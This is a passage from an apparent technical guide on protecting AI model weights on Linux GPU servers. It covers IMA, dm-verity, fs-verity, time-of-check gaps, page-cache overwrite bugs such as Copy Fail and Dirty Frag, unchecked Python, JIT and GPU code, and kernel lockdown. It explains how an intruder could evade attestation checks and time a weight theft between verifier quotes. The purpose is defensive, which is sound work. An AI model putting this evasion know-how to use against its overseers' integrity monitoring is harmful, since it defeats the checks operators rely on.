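Keys can also be trusted too broadly. Depending on the kernel's configuration, the certificates that can approve additions to the `.ima` keyring may include those the firmware uses for Secure Boot. Anyone who controls one of those signing keys could then approve a new key for signing files. Kernel build options can restrict this role to certificate authorities, which reduces the number of keys involved. Built-in fs-verity signatures have no such separation of roles, because the kernel accepts any key in their keyring for any file.

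## Finding the gaps between checking and use

Each check described so far happens at one moment. The firmware hashes a bootloader before starting it, IMA hashes a file at first use, and dm-verity checks a block as the kernel reads it from the disk. If an attacker changes something after the check but before the use, the node uses a version that was never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

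### When IMA hashes a file again

Linux normally reads files through the page cache. The first read of a program brings its contents into memory in pages, usually 4 KiB each, and later reads use that copy. When memory runs short, the kernel discards unmodified pages because it can read them from the disk again.

IMA hashes a file through the same cache, then marks the inode as measured. Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues' *ima_main.c*, the kernel source file for these checks, shows that after the last program writing to a file closes it, the kernel compares the file's change counter with the value it saved when it took the hash. If the two differ, or the filesystem provides no counter, the kernel removes the mark and hashes the file again at its next use. A change that bypasses the filesystem does not update the counter, so the kernel keeps the old hash.

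A missing counter leads to extra hashing, which is the safer error because it wastes time but hides nothing. For example, since Linux 6.13, IMA has rechecked unchanged programs whenever they start from an overlay on top of the XFS filesystem, an arrangement that container hosts may use. Layton (2026), in *[PATCH v2] ima*, reviewed a fix proposed by Frederick Lawler of Cloudflare.

According to a comment in the source, when the kernel runs a program, it runs exactly what it measured. The kernel does not start a program that is open for writing, and does not open a running program for writing.

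The same file describes a way around the check on mapped files. A program can map a file as data and later ask the kernel to make that memory executable. The kernel cannot hash the file at that point because of the order in which it takes locks. If an appraisal rule covers the file, the kernel denies the request. On a node that only measures, the kernel allows the request and adds no entry.

### Files open for reading and writing at once

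One program can read a data file or a shared library while another writes to it, so the hash may not match what the reader gets. IMA does not prevent this, but it adds a violation to the measurement list. Zohar (2025), in *ima*, defines two kinds:

- **Open-writers:** a program opens a file for reading while another already has it open for writing. The hash may cover a half-finished version.
- **ToMToU** (time of measure, time of use): a program opens a file for writing while another already has it open for reading. The reader may get contents that differ from the hash.

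A violation appears in the list with a template hash of all zeros, but the kernel extends PCR 10 with a value of all ones. The verifier has to make the same substitution when it replays the list, or the replay will fail on a healthy node.

Many violations are harmless, for example when someone reads a log that a service is still writing. The kernel used to record a new violation every time this happened. Zohar (2025), in *[GIT PULL] integrity*, submitted limits for Linux 6.15. The kernel now records only one open-writers violation until the last writer closes the file, and at most one ToMToU violation each time a program opens the file for reading. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how often a file changed.

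An operator can exclude logs from the IMA policy and treat a violation on a program or library as an alarm. Sassu (2025) proposed a tool that opens files for reading and writing, in both orders, and checks that IMA reports the violation, which would be a useful test after a kernel upgrade.

### A disk that returns different data later

Bohling, Mueller and colleagues attacked IMA from below the filesystem in *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2020). Their attacker controls a disk or its firmware, perhaps after tampering with it during delivery or maintenance, but does not touch the TPM or the boot settings. The disk returns the original file on the first read, when IMA hashes it, and an altered one on later reads.

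The experiment used a disk simulated in QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. The virtual machine had 512 MiB of memory and ran Ubuntu 20.04 with Linux 5.4 and IMA appraisal in enforce mode. A test program contained a large array of known values and reported any that had changed.

A 1 MiB program that ran immediately was safe because the kernel used the cached copy and did not read the disk again. A 768 MiB program did not fit in memory, so the kernel had to read most of it twice. The disk altered 201,202 of the program's 201,216 pages, and IMA did not detect the changes.

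In the next test, smaller programs waited two minutes while other software used up memory. The table shows how much of the array the disk altered when the array was part of the program's code:

| Program size | 1 MiB used by other software | 128 MiB | 256 MiB | 384 MiB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MiB | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 64 MiB | 0% | 0.6% | 64% | 100% |
| 256 MiB | 12% | 48% | 84% | 100% |
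| 384 MiB | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

These are averages over 20 runs according to the paper's text, or 50 according to its table caption. Either way, they show that the attack works on whatever the kernel has discarded and must read again.

In the last test, the researchers ran a 1 MiB program twice and emptied the page cache in between. The second run used the altered array in full, again without a new hash. They had cleared only the cached file contents and left the kernel's inode records in memory. IMA's mark disappears along with the inode record, so clearing both should have triggered a new hash.

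The experiment shows that the flaw in IMA exists, but not how easily someone could build such a disk. The simulated disk had the target file's exact location, and the kernel sometimes read that area while mounting the filesystem, which added a read before the program started. Bohling and colleagues consider small embedded controllers the most likely targets because they have little memory. A GPU server has far more, but loading 1 TB of weights through the page cache could also push out pages of programs that have been idle for days.

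In recent source code, the kernel still hashes an ordinary file once and hashes it again only if it detects a change. Disk firmware can return different data without changing the counter in memory, so the original weakness remains for ordinary files.

### Why checking each block helps

With `check_at_most_once` off, dm-verity checks a block every time it is read from the disk, so an altered block fails the check even if an earlier read returned the original.

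fs-verity does the same for individual files, and Linux kernel documentation gives malicious disk firmware as a reason for it. In 2020, kernel developers were still discussing how IMA could use it. IMA now accepts fs-verity digests, so an operator can close this gap for read-only files, including the weights.

Including the dm-verity root hash in a measured UKI, or an fs-verity digest in an IMA entry, largely addresses Bohling and colleagues' objection that these features give a remote verifier weaker evidence because they do not use the TPM. Neither feature can protect files that have to change, a limit they also named and which still applies.

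They also discussed several other defences:

- **Authenticated disk encryption.** A disk without the key cannot produce a valid block of its choice, although it might be able to return an older one.
- **Random rereads.** The kernel could read some blocks again and compare them with the first read. This catches an attack only with some probability.
- **Block-by-block measurement in IMA.** The TPM is slow, so they suggested blocks of perhaps 4 MiB. Even then, 1 TB of weights would add about 238,000 entries to the list.
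- **Checking program memory.** A research system called DRIVE compares a running program with the memory contents that its file should produce. It would detect altered code, but it is complex and had no open-source version.

### Bugs that overwrite the cached copy

Checking every disk read does not protect a page that is already in memory. Several Linux bugs let an ordinary user overwrite such pages. vuln.today's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* traces this family of bugs back to Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), which it credits to Max Kellermann in 2022.

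The 2026 bugs have a similar cause. To avoid copying data, one part of the kernel can pass a cached page to another. If the second part wrongly treats the page as its own working memory, it may write its results there, for example when decrypting data in place. A user who only has permission to read the file can therefore change its cached copy.

CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) confirms that Copy Fail let any user write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any readable file. The kernel does not mark the page as modified, so it never writes the change back to disk. A 732-byte Python script used this to alter a program that runs with root privileges. The script worked reliably because it did not depend on timing.

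Other bugs followed within weeks. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) describes Dirty Frag, an exploit that combines two of them. One bug requires a user namespace, which rootless containers also need and Ubuntu restricts. The other requires the `rxrpc` networking module, which many distributions leave out but Ubuntu loads by default. Each bug therefore works on systems where the other may fail.

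According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, an agreement gave developers until 12 May to prepare patches for Dirty Frag. On 7 May, another developer who didn't know about the agreement published a related bug after reading public kernel changes. The details of Dirty Frag came out before the patches were complete.

*Fragnesia Is Yet Another Dirty Frag Style Linux Kernel Exploit* (Borisov) covers the next exploit, Fragnesia. The Russian news article *На диске всё чисто, а root уже взяли* (Antipov, 2026) covers pedit COW, which appeared in June.

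| Bug | Public since | Affected part of the kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) | 2022 | Pipes between programs |
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | April 2026 | Encryption interface for user programs |
| Dirty Frag | May 2026 | IPsec encryption and the RxRPC network protocol |
| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | May 2026 | IPsec over TCP |
| pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331) | June 2026 | Network traffic control |
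| ZDI-CAN-33367 | October 2026 | A networking path that the Dirty Frag fix missed |

The last of these, which Mascellino reported in October, is the flaw with a working exploit and no merged fix. The support company TuxCare used the exploit to become root on current versions of AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu. With five such bugs in six months, one of them left behind by an earlier fix, an assessor should expect more of them.

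### What each check would have seen

Suppose an intruder on the example node overwrites part of a cached system program on Thursday. dm-verity and fs-verity do not recheck pages already in memory. The boot PCRs stay the same, and IMA records no violation because nobody opened the file for writing.

IMA detects the overwrite if it hashes the program for the first time afterward, because it reads the altered pages from the cache. The unapproved hash then appears in the list, or appraisal blocks the program. If IMA has already hashed the program since boot, it does not hash it again, because the overwrite leaves the change counter the same. After three days of normal operation, most programs that run regularly already have an entry in the list.

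Using fs-verity digests removes even this chance of detecting the altered pages. The kernel takes the digest from the file's hash tree instead of hashing the contents, so it should get the approved value despite the changes.

| Check | Disk returns different data on a later read | Overwrite before IMA's first hash | Overwrite after IMA's first hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boot measurements | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |
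| IMA with an ordinary file hash | Misses it | Records or blocks the altered file | Misses it |
| IMA with an fs-verity digest | fs-verity refuses the block | Misses it | Misses it |
| dm-verity | Refuses the block | Misses it | Misses it |

CERT/CC warns that Copy Fail bypasses checksums. This is true for a tool that reads the disk directly and for a saved result such as IMA's. A tool that reads the file normally gets the altered copy, so comparing that copy's hash with a known good value would reveal the change. Comparing the running program with its file might not reveal it, because both could come from the same altered pages.

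The alteration lasts until the kernel discards the page or the node restarts, as Borisov notes about Fragnesia. Afterwards the file looks normal again, but any root session the intruder opened can continue.

Containers share cached pages whenever they read the same underlying file, according to Xint, the team whose AI tool helped find Copy Fail. An intruder in one container could therefore alter a program that another container runs from the same image layer. CERT/CC says virtual machines confine the bug because each has its own kernel and memory.

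Until a patch is available, the operator can disable the affected part of the kernel. If the code vulnerable to Copy Fail is a loadable module, a configuration file can block it. If the code is built into the kernel, CERT/CC gives a boot parameter that stops it from starting. Boot measurements normally cover the kernel command line, so a verifier can confirm remotely that a node started with this parameter. The verifier cannot confirm that the configuration file is in place unless a verified image or an IMA rule covers it. Blocking the modules behind Dirty Frag also disables IPsec, which some clusters use to encrypt traffic between nodes.

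### Gaps during start-up and sleep

Firmware can have the same flaw as Bohling's disk. A server may check its early firmware in the flash chip, then read some of it from the chip again when running it. A device in place of the chip could return the approved code for the check and different code for the later read. The boot PCRs would still contain the approved hash.

The remedy is to copy the firmware into memory that the flash chip cannot change, check that copy, and run only that copy. A quote does not show whether a server does this, so an assessor has to ask the manufacturer and confirm that the node has the current firmware.

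Suspending a computer to memory creates a different problem, because the kernel stays loaded while the TPM may lose power. The operating system should send the TPM a command to save its PCRs before sleep, and the firmware should send one to restore them on waking. If the TPM has no saved state and the firmware mishandles the error, the PCRs can return to zero while the old kernel continues to run. An attacker with root could then extend them with hashes from a clean boot log, and a quote would match that log even though the running kernel had not booted that way.

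The TPM's reset counter would increase, but a verifier could mistake this for an ordinary reboot. Comparing the counter with the operator's record of reboots would distinguish the two. Firmware updates can correct the error handling, but a GPU server has little reason to sleep, so the operator can disable suspend instead.

### Theft between two quotes

The verifier's polling interval leaves a much longer gap. Copying 1 TB, or 8,000 gigabits, takes 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. If the copying starts at a random moment in a 300-second interval, it finishes before the next quote whenever it starts in the first 220 seconds:

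```
P = (300 - 80) / 300 = 73%
```

For a copying time T and an interval I, the general formula is:

```
P = max(0, 1 - T / I)
```

At 10 Gbit/s, copying takes 800 seconds, so the thief can never finish between two quotes. Two or three quotes fall within the theft, but much of the data may leave before the first:

| Interval | Theft finishes before the next quote at 100 Gbit/s | Most data lost before the next quote at 100 Gbit/s | Most data lost before the next quote at 10 Gbit/s |
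| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 s | 73% | 1 TB | 375 GB |
| 120 s | 33% | 1 TB | 150 GB |
| 60 s | 0% | 750 GB | 75 GB |
| 10 s | 0% | 125 GB | 12.5 GB |

Cutting off the node also takes time. If it takes three seconds, as in the Keylime test on rented servers, the loss at a 10-second interval and 100 Gbit/s rises to about 163 GB. At such short intervals, the verifier must also request only new list entries, because reading a full list can take longer than the interval.

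The 73% figure assumes that the thief starts at a random time. An intruder with root can watch the requests arrive and start just after one, which raises the figure to 100%. The verifier can prevent this by making its requests unpredictable. If they arrive independently at random, 300 seconds apart on average, the chance that none arrives during an 80-second theft is e^(-80/300), or about 77%, regardless of when the thief starts. If the average gap is 60 seconds, the chance falls to about 26%.

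Shorter intervals help only if the evidence would show the compromise. Let q be the probability that it does. With regular quotes and a random start, the chance that a quote reveals the theft while it is under way is:

```
q * min(1, T / I)
```

For the example node at 100 Gbit/s, this is 0.27q. If the intruder uses a stolen login key or overwrites a program that IMA has already hashed, q may be close to zero, whatever the interval.

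Evidence can also appear before the copying begins. If an intruder runs an unapproved program from the disk and then spends 20 minutes looking for the weights, the verifier receives four quotes in which it could notice the program. The verifier therefore has from the first visible trace until the end of the theft to detect the intrusion.

The operator can also slow the theft by limiting the node's outgoing traffic. A limit of 10 Gbit/s reduces the possible loss between quotes as much as shortening the interval between them from 300 to 30 seconds. Unlike a shorter interval, the limit also slows a theft that leaves no trace in the quotes.

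## Covering Python, JIT-compiled and GPU code

Much of the code in a machine-learning job reaches the node as data. Python reads scripts as ordinary files, JIT compilers generate new code while the job runs, and the GPU runs instructions that the host's processor never executes. An intruder can therefore change what a job does while every entry in the IMA measurement list still matches the allowlist.

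### One training launch

Suppose the example node also fine-tunes its model with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. An ordinary account called `trainer` starts the job directly on the host:

```
torchrun --nproc-per-node=8 train.py --config run.yaml
```

`torchrun` is PyTorch's launcher, which starts one copy of the training script for each GPU. Keylime's demonstration policy measures programs, files mapped as executable code, and kernel modules. Under that policy, the launch has these effects on the list:

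1. **The launcher.** `torchrun` is a short Python script that the shell runs directly. The kernel hashes it and the Python interpreter.
2. **Shared libraries.** Python maps the PyTorch and CUDA libraries into memory, and the kernel hashes each one.
3. **Python modules.** Python imports thousands of files of Python code. None adds an entry.
4. **The training script.** `torchrun` starts eight Python processes and passes `train.py` to each. The interpreter already has an entry, and the script gets none.
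5. **Configuration.** The script reads `run.yaml`, which adds no entry.
6. **The checkpoint.** The script loads saved weights, possibly as pickled Python objects that can contain code. This adds no entry either.
7. **Compiled CPU code.** PyTorch may compile new shared libraries during the run. The kernel hashes them when Python maps them, unless they are on an excluded filesystem such as tmpfs.
8. **Compiled GPU code.** PyTorch also compiles code for the GPUs, which adds no entry.

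If someone adds a line to `train.py` that sends every checkpoint to an outside server, the list stays the same.

### Running a script directly or through Python

When a user runs `./train.py`, the kernel treats the script as a program. It hashes the script, finds the interpreter's name in the first line, then hashes and starts Python. With `python3 train.py`, the kernel starts only Python, which then opens the script like any other file.

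| How the code starts | Entries under the demonstration policy |
| --- | --- |
| `./train.py` | The script and the interpreter |
| `python3 train.py` | The interpreter |
| `python3 -c "..."` | The interpreter, since the code is not in a file |
| `import helper` in a script | None for a module written in Python |

If another program has already used the same interpreter since boot, `python3 train.py` adds nothing at all.

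Making `train.py` executable doesn't help by itself, because `torchrun` normally passes the script to Python. Its `--no-python` option runs the script directly, so `train.py` gets an entry, but the modules it imports do not.

Python also saves compiled copies of modules in `.pyc` files. By default, it uses a compiled copy if the modification time and size recorded in it match those of the source file. A tool that hashes only the source files can therefore approve a module while Python runs an altered `.pyc`.

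### The kernel's check for interpreters

Since Linux 6.14, an interpreter can check with the kernel before it runs a script. Kees Cook, in *[GIT PULL] AT_EXECVE_CHECK introduction for v6.14-rc1*, submitted the feature, which Mickaël Salaün developed. It adds a flag, `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, to `execveat`, a system call that normally starts a program. An interpreter that supports the flag works like this:

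1. Python opens `train.py`.
2. Python passes the open file to `execveat` with the flag set.
3. The kernel makes the checks it would make before starting a program, including file permissions, mount options and security policies, but starts nothing.
4. IMA measures or appraises the file if its policy has a matching rule for programs.
5. The kernel returns success or an error, and Python decides whether to run the script.

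Zohar (2024) added the IMA step in *[PATCH v23 8/8] ima*. Her patch uses different audit messages for these checks because the kernel cannot force an interpreter to act on the result.

Two settings on each process, called secure bits, control the last step. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) defines the four combinations:

| `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` | `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` | What the interpreter should do |
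| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Make the check but run everything |
| 1 | 0 | Refuse files that fail the check, but accept typed commands |
| 0 | 1 | Run any script file, but refuse typed commands and code given as an argument |
| 1 | 1 | Refuse both |

With both bits at 0, an operator can see which scripts would fail before blocking any. Setting both to 1 suits a service, such as the training job, that runs only trusted scripts. The operator should also lock the bits so that the job cannot clear them.

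The bits work only if the process that starts Python is trustworthy. An intruder who controls that process can run other code instead or hide the bits from Python.

File permissions are an obstacle to adopting the check. Berger (2024), in *[PATCH v2] ima*, pointed out that it requires a script to have execute permission, which running the script with `python foo.py` does not require today. An interpreter that always enforced the result would break many working scripts. A script without execute permission would probably get no IMA entry either, because the kernel should reject it before IMA hashes it.

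A script can also change between the check and the moment Python reads it. *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (Salaün, 2025) proposed a way for interpreters to block writes to a script while they use it. Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's file code, rejected it, arguing that applications should solve the problem themselves and that letting programs make arbitrary files unwritable would cause failures elsewhere.

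In the same discussion, Sassu warned that remote attestation could miss such a change. A program could open the script for writing, wait for IMA to hash the approved contents, and then alter them. IMA did not look for violations during this check because its design relied on the kernel to prevent writes to a running program. Sassu proposed adding the missing test. Aleksa Sarai noted that fs-verity or dm-verity would block the attack anyway by making the script read-only.

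Andy Lutomirski also raised the concern that the kernel has no information about which interpreter will run the file. An approved Python script might do something quite different if someone passed it to bash.

### Adoption in Python and shells

The feature works only with interpreters that support it. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference listed Python, Perl, Bash and the C library as software that still needed changes. A user proposed adding support to CPython, the standard version of Python, in a Python discussion forum thread titled *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*. A respondent writing as a CPython developer did not think this was "on the table currently", partly because users would expect complete protection and the project lacks the staff to promise it.

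The respondent suggested audit hooks instead. These let an operator build a modified Python that calls a checking function when certain events occur. The operator then has to maintain that build and prevent jobs from using another interpreter.

The user who made the proposal had found an open issue for Perl but no sign of work on bash. *[PATCH OLK-6.6 0/6] Script execution control*, by Gu Bowen and others, brought the kernel check and its IMA support to the 6.6 kernel of openEuler, a Linux distribution. openEuler also has a bash patch, *only scripts verified by execveat are allowed to run* by wangyuhang (2024), which makes the shell refuse a script that fails the check.

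The patched bash enforces the result only if the kernel command line contains `exec_check.bash=1`, which a verifier can confirm from the boot measurements. It does not read the secure bits. The patch changes only how bash opens a script file named at start-up, so commands passed with `bash -c` are not checked.

The Linux 7.2 kernel documentation still leaves the check to each interpreter. In 2026, an assessor should assume that Python and bash do not make it unless the vendor can demonstrate it with an unapproved test script.

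### Code that the job compiles while it runs

Just-in-time (JIT) compilation turns a program into machine code during the run. PyTorch's `torch.compile` uses it to speed up models:

1. PyTorch records the operations in the model's Python code.
2. Its compiler combines these operations and writes new source code. For GPUs, this is mostly in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programs.
3. Triton translates the code into PTX, NVIDIA's portable assembly language, and then into machine code for the GPU in the node.
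4. PyTorch loads the result and usually saves it for later runs.

When a job loads a library that contains PTX but no machine code suited to the node's GPUs, the CUDA driver compiles the PTX.

The operator cannot easily list the hashes of JIT-compiled code in advance, because the compiler's output depends on the model, the sizes of its inputs, the GPU, and the versions of PyTorch, Triton and the driver. Triton can also time several versions of a GPU function and keep the fastest, so two identical nodes may end up with different code.

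| Source of the code | Usual location | Entry under the demonstration policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python code from `torch.compile` | A directory under `/tmp` | None |
| CPU libraries from `torch.compile` and Triton | The same directory, or Triton's own cache | An unknown hash, or none on tmpfs |
| GPU code from Triton | The same directory, or Triton's own cache | None |
| GPU code from the CUDA driver | `.nv/ComputeCache` in the home directory | None |
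| CPU code that math libraries generate | Anonymous memory | None |

A new CPU library would make Keylime fail the node, and excluding the cache directory would let an intruder put other libraries there. Appraisal is even less compatible with `torch.compile`, because a rule requiring signatures on all shared libraries blocks the ones PyTorch has just compiled.

Caches also let a change persist across jobs. An intruder who controls the `trainer` account can alter a cached file, and the next launch may load it. Some of PyTorch's cache entries are pickled objects, so loading an altered one can run code on the host as well as on the GPU.

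### Code on the GPU

IMA's rules for executable code do not apply to GPU code, because the host's processor never runs it. The job reads the code as data, and the driver copies it into GPU memory.

IMA hashes whole files, so the hash of a CUDA library also covers the GPU code built into it. But the measurement list cannot show which GPU functions ran, or whether GPU memory still contains the code that the driver copied there. dm-verity and fs-verity have the same limits.

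Altered GPU code can read the weights that its own process has loaded and change the job's results. It would normally need host code to send the weights off the node. A model server could unintentionally send them if the altered code placed parts of the weights in the server's replies.

### Model files that run code

Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can include calls to almost any Python function. PyTorch's standard function for loading checkpoints, `torch.load`, uses pickle. Loading a malicious checkpoint can therefore run code with the job's permissions, even though the interpreter and script are unchanged.

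The option `weights_only=True` restricts which functions a checkpoint may call. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, CVE-2025-32434 let a crafted checkpoint run code despite this option. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the option the default. The IMA list can help an operator find nodes that have run a vulnerable version, but it cannot show whether anyone loaded a malicious checkpoint.

The safetensors format doesn't use pickle and has no instruction for calling a function. A file contains a description of each tensor's type, shape and position, followed by the tensors' values. A bug in the program that reads the file could still be exploitable. Some models also come with Python files, which loading software can run if the user allows it, so an operator has to check the whole model directory.

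Training checkpoints are harder to convert than finished weights because they often contain settings, counters and other Python objects, which the job would have to save separately. Even loading an old checkpoint with `weights_only=True` can fail if it contains custom objects whose types the operator hasn't approved.

A signature or an fs-verity digest shows that a checkpoint is the approved one, but a pickled checkpoint may still be unsafe to load if the person who approved it never examined its contents.

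### Measuring everything the job reads

A policy that measures every file root reads would cover the job's scripts, modules and configuration only if the job ran as root. Running the job as root would give root access to an intruder who exploited a flaw in it. A rule that measures every file the `trainer` account reads would cover the same files without that risk.

Wang suspected that measuring all reads would be unmanageable and too slow. The number of modules alone is probably tolerable, since 4,000 extra entries would add about six seconds to a full check at the rate Gedela and Yaswanth measured. Data would add more overhead, so the operator would have to exclude training data and either exclude the weights or use fs-verity for them.

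Compiled Python files complicate the allowlist because a `.pyc` normally contains the modification time of its source file, so two installations of the same package can produce `.pyc` files with different hashes. Building the environment once and copying it to every node avoids this. Python can also create `.pyc` files that record a hash of the source instead of its modification time.

### Pinning the container and the environment

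A container digest is a hash that identifies an image's contents and settings. If the operator requests an image by digest rather than a name such as `latest`, the node cannot silently download a different version. The container software normally checks the hashes when it downloads and unpacks the image, not each time a program reads a file. Root can therefore alter the unpacked files later unless dm-verity or fs-verity protects them.

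The verifier also needs evidence of which digest the node used. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that provides this evidence on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host. The system hashes container images, deployment instructions and configuration files as they load. The hashes can reveal an extra container that cluster software has added to a job, which the customer might otherwise not notice.

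The system also labels each event with the workload that caused it, so one customer's evidence need not include another's. IMA keeps a single list for the whole machine, so it cannot separate evidence this way. However, a program inside the virtual machine signs the evidence, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel could probably get false evidence signed.

For the training job, the operator could put Python, its packages, `train.py` and `run.yaml` on a read-only dm-verity volume. A measured root hash then covers all these files. Because the volume is read-only, software that installs packages into it at launch will fail, and the operator has to build a new volume for every change.

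A read-only volume does not force the job to use the files on it. An intruder can still run `python3 /tmp/other.py`. Mounting `/tmp` with the `noexec` option does not prevent this, because Python only needs to read the script. The option does block loading shared libraries from `/tmp`, so it can break `torch.compile` unless the operator moves the `torch.compile` cache elsewhere.

### Restricting code generation

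| Choice | What it gains | What it costs or breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn off `torch.compile` | Removes most code that PyTorch creates during a run | The job may run more slowly, and software that calls Triton directly still compiles code |
| Ship machine code for the node's GPUs and turn off the driver's PTX compiler | GPU code is in library files that have known hashes | Libraries that contain only PTX for that GPU fail |
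| Compile the whole model in advance | The operator can sign the result | Models whose Python code branches on their data may not export, and training is harder to support than serving |
| Forbid memory that is writable and executable | Blocks a common way to run injected code on the host | Some JIT compilers fail, and PyTorch's CPU math libraries may fail or run more slowly |
| Sign the compilation cache | The job can reuse code compiled on a trusted machine | Any change in software, GPU type or input size may require a new cache |

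The memory restriction suits an ordinary system service better than a machine-learning job. `torch.compile` can often work under the restriction because PyTorch saves compiled CPU code as a library file and then maps that file. Numba, a compiler for numerical Python code, generates machine code directly in memory and would probably fail. The restriction has no effect on GPU memory.

PyTorch can export its compilation cache as a single bundle, but it does not check who made the bundle. The operator would need to sign the bundle and have a protected launch script verify the signature before loading it. If the job receives an input size that the bundle does not cover, PyTorch will compile new code unless the operator has disabled this.

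A job that repeats the same work can use a verified environment and a signed cache with little disruption. Researchers who change code every hour would have to rebuild both constantly, so isolating their experiments on nodes without the most valuable weights may be more practical than approving every file.

### Coverage of the example job

The verified set-up in this table keeps the job's files on a dm-verity volume, uses GPU code compiled in advance, and turns off further compilation. It assumes that the kernel is intact, that boot measurements cover the root hash, and that the job uses only files from that volume.

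| Part of the job | Demonstration policy | All reads by `trainer` measured | Verified set-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python and `torchrun` | Hash | Hash | Covered |
| Shared libraries and their built-in GPU code | Hash | Hash | Covered |
| `train.py` and imported modules | Nothing | Hash | Covered |
| `run.yaml` | Nothing | Hash | Covered |
| Command-line options and environment variables | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
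| Starting checkpoint | Nothing | Hash, with a long delay for large files | Covered, but a pickle can still run code |
| CPU libraries compiled during the run | Unknown hash, or nothing on tmpfs | Unknown hash, or nothing on tmpfs | Replaced by approved files |
| GPU code compiled during the run | Nothing | Unknown hash if the job reads it from a disk cache | Replaced by approved files |
| Code already in host or GPU memory | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

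## Keeping root out of the kernel with lockdown mode

Every protection described so far relies on an intact kernel. An intruder with root who can write to kernel memory can make IMA stop recording, and the verifier would still accept every quote.

Lockdown mode makes the kernel refuse requests that would let root alter kernel memory or, in a stricter setting, read it. The Linux man-pages entry *kernel_lockdown(7)* dates the feature to Linux 5.4. Lockdown blocks access through interfaces that work as designed, so it does not stop an exploit for a kernel bug.

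### Root's ordinary ways into the kernel

mjg59, the blog of the Linux developer Matthew Garrett, calls the historical boundary between root and the kernel very porous. Without lockdown, root may be able to:

- load an unsigned module, which then runs with the kernel's full privilege
- write to physical memory through `/dev/mem`, which presents it as a file
- use kexec to start a different kernel, while the boot PCRs still describe the first one
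- set a device's registers so that the device itself writes into kernel memory
- replace an ACPI table, a description of the hardware that can contain small programs for the kernel to interpret, with one that overwrites the kernel

For years few people objected to root being able to modify the running kernel, because root could replace the kernel file on the disk anyway. Garrett (2017), in *Why lock down the kernel*, argued that the boundary between root and the kernel becomes interesting only once root can't replace that file. Secure Boot created this situation, but root could still get around it by patching the running kernel and installing a program that repeats the patch after every restart, and the boot measurements would look clean each time.

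Linux already divides root's powers into units called capabilities, which a program can give up. Garrett rejected adding a new capability for this purpose because existing programs drop any capability they don't recognise as necessary. Some would lose access they needed and stop working, and those that kept the capability would remain insecure.

### Integrity and confidentiality modes

Lockdown has two levels. The table groups most of the restrictions in the kernel source by Howells, in *Lock down the kernel*.

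| Kind of access | Blocked in integrity mode | Also blocked in confidentiality mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel memory as a file | `/dev/mem`, `/dev/kmem` | `/proc/kcore` |
| Code | Unsigned modules, kexec of unsigned kernels | Probes on kernel functions (kprobes) |
| Hardware | Direct PCI access, I/O ports, the processor's control registers, replacement ACPI tables | Nothing more |
| BPF programs | Writing to the memory of user programs | Reading kernel memory |
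| Debugging | debugfs, a filesystem of debugging controls | tracefs and some uses of the profiler perf |
| Memory saved to disk | Hibernation | Nothing more |

The manual page lists kprobes among the restricted features but does not show which lockdown level restricts each feature. An assessor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that integrity mode blocks kprobes.

Integrity mode keeps root from changing the kernel. Confidentiality mode is for kernels that hold secrets root should not see, and mjg59 gives the EVM key as an example.

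For the example node, integrity mode matters more. Root doesn't need to read kernel memory to steal the weights, because it can open the file or inspect the model server.

Module signatures are one part of this protection. The kernel can require them without lockdown, if the operator builds it that way or adds `module.sig_enforce=1` to its command line. When root loads a module, the kernel then checks the signature at the end of the file against the public keys it trusts. But root could still turn the requirement off by writing to kernel memory another way. This is why the lockdown maintainers refused *[PATCH v2 0/3] Allow individual features to be locked down*, a proposal by Nikolay Borisov (2025) of SUSE. Nicolas Bouchinet, one of the maintainers, warned that locking a single feature would give a false sense of security. In rejecting the change, Bouchinet (2025) added that root can get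 around most of the restrictions when they are active one at a time.

### Switching lockdown on

An operator can set a default lockdown level when building the kernel, put `lockdown=integrity` on the kernel command line, or write the level to `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown` after boot. The build options that TU Dortmund reproduces leave lockdown off by default. They also include an option to activate lockdown early, before the kernel reads boot settings that lockdown may need to restrict.

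Howells' source applies the same test to all three methods:

```
if (kernel_locked_down >= level)
        return -EPERM;
```

The kernel returns an error unless the new lockdown level is higher than the current one. Root can therefore raise the level from integrity to confidentiality, but lowering it again requires a restart. An attacker who controls kernel memory can change the stored level directly.

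Distribution kernels start lockdown automatically on a machine that boots with Secure Boot, as the manual page describes, but the standard kernel does not. Mahfooz (2025), in *[PATCH 0/2] Secure Boot lock down*, noted that all major distributions had carried their own patches for this and proposed a common version.

Bouchinet (2025) answered that kernel developers had decided against the same idea in 2017. He objected that users who wanted lockdown off would also have to turn off Secure Boot. A kernel command-line option would avoid this, but most distributions do not protect the command line, so root could edit it and reboot. He recommended setting lockdown on a command line inside a signed UKI. In May 2026, ALT Linux (2026) was still adding its own patches to kernels 7.0 and 7.1.

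These separate patches can fail. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-1272* describes Fedora kernels, from version 6.12, that started with lockdown off and gave no warning. Root could load unsigned modules even though the machine's owner had good reason to think Secure Boot prevented it. The flaw did not affect Red Hat's supported products. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1272* (2026) lists its severity as 7.7 out of 10.

### What root can still do

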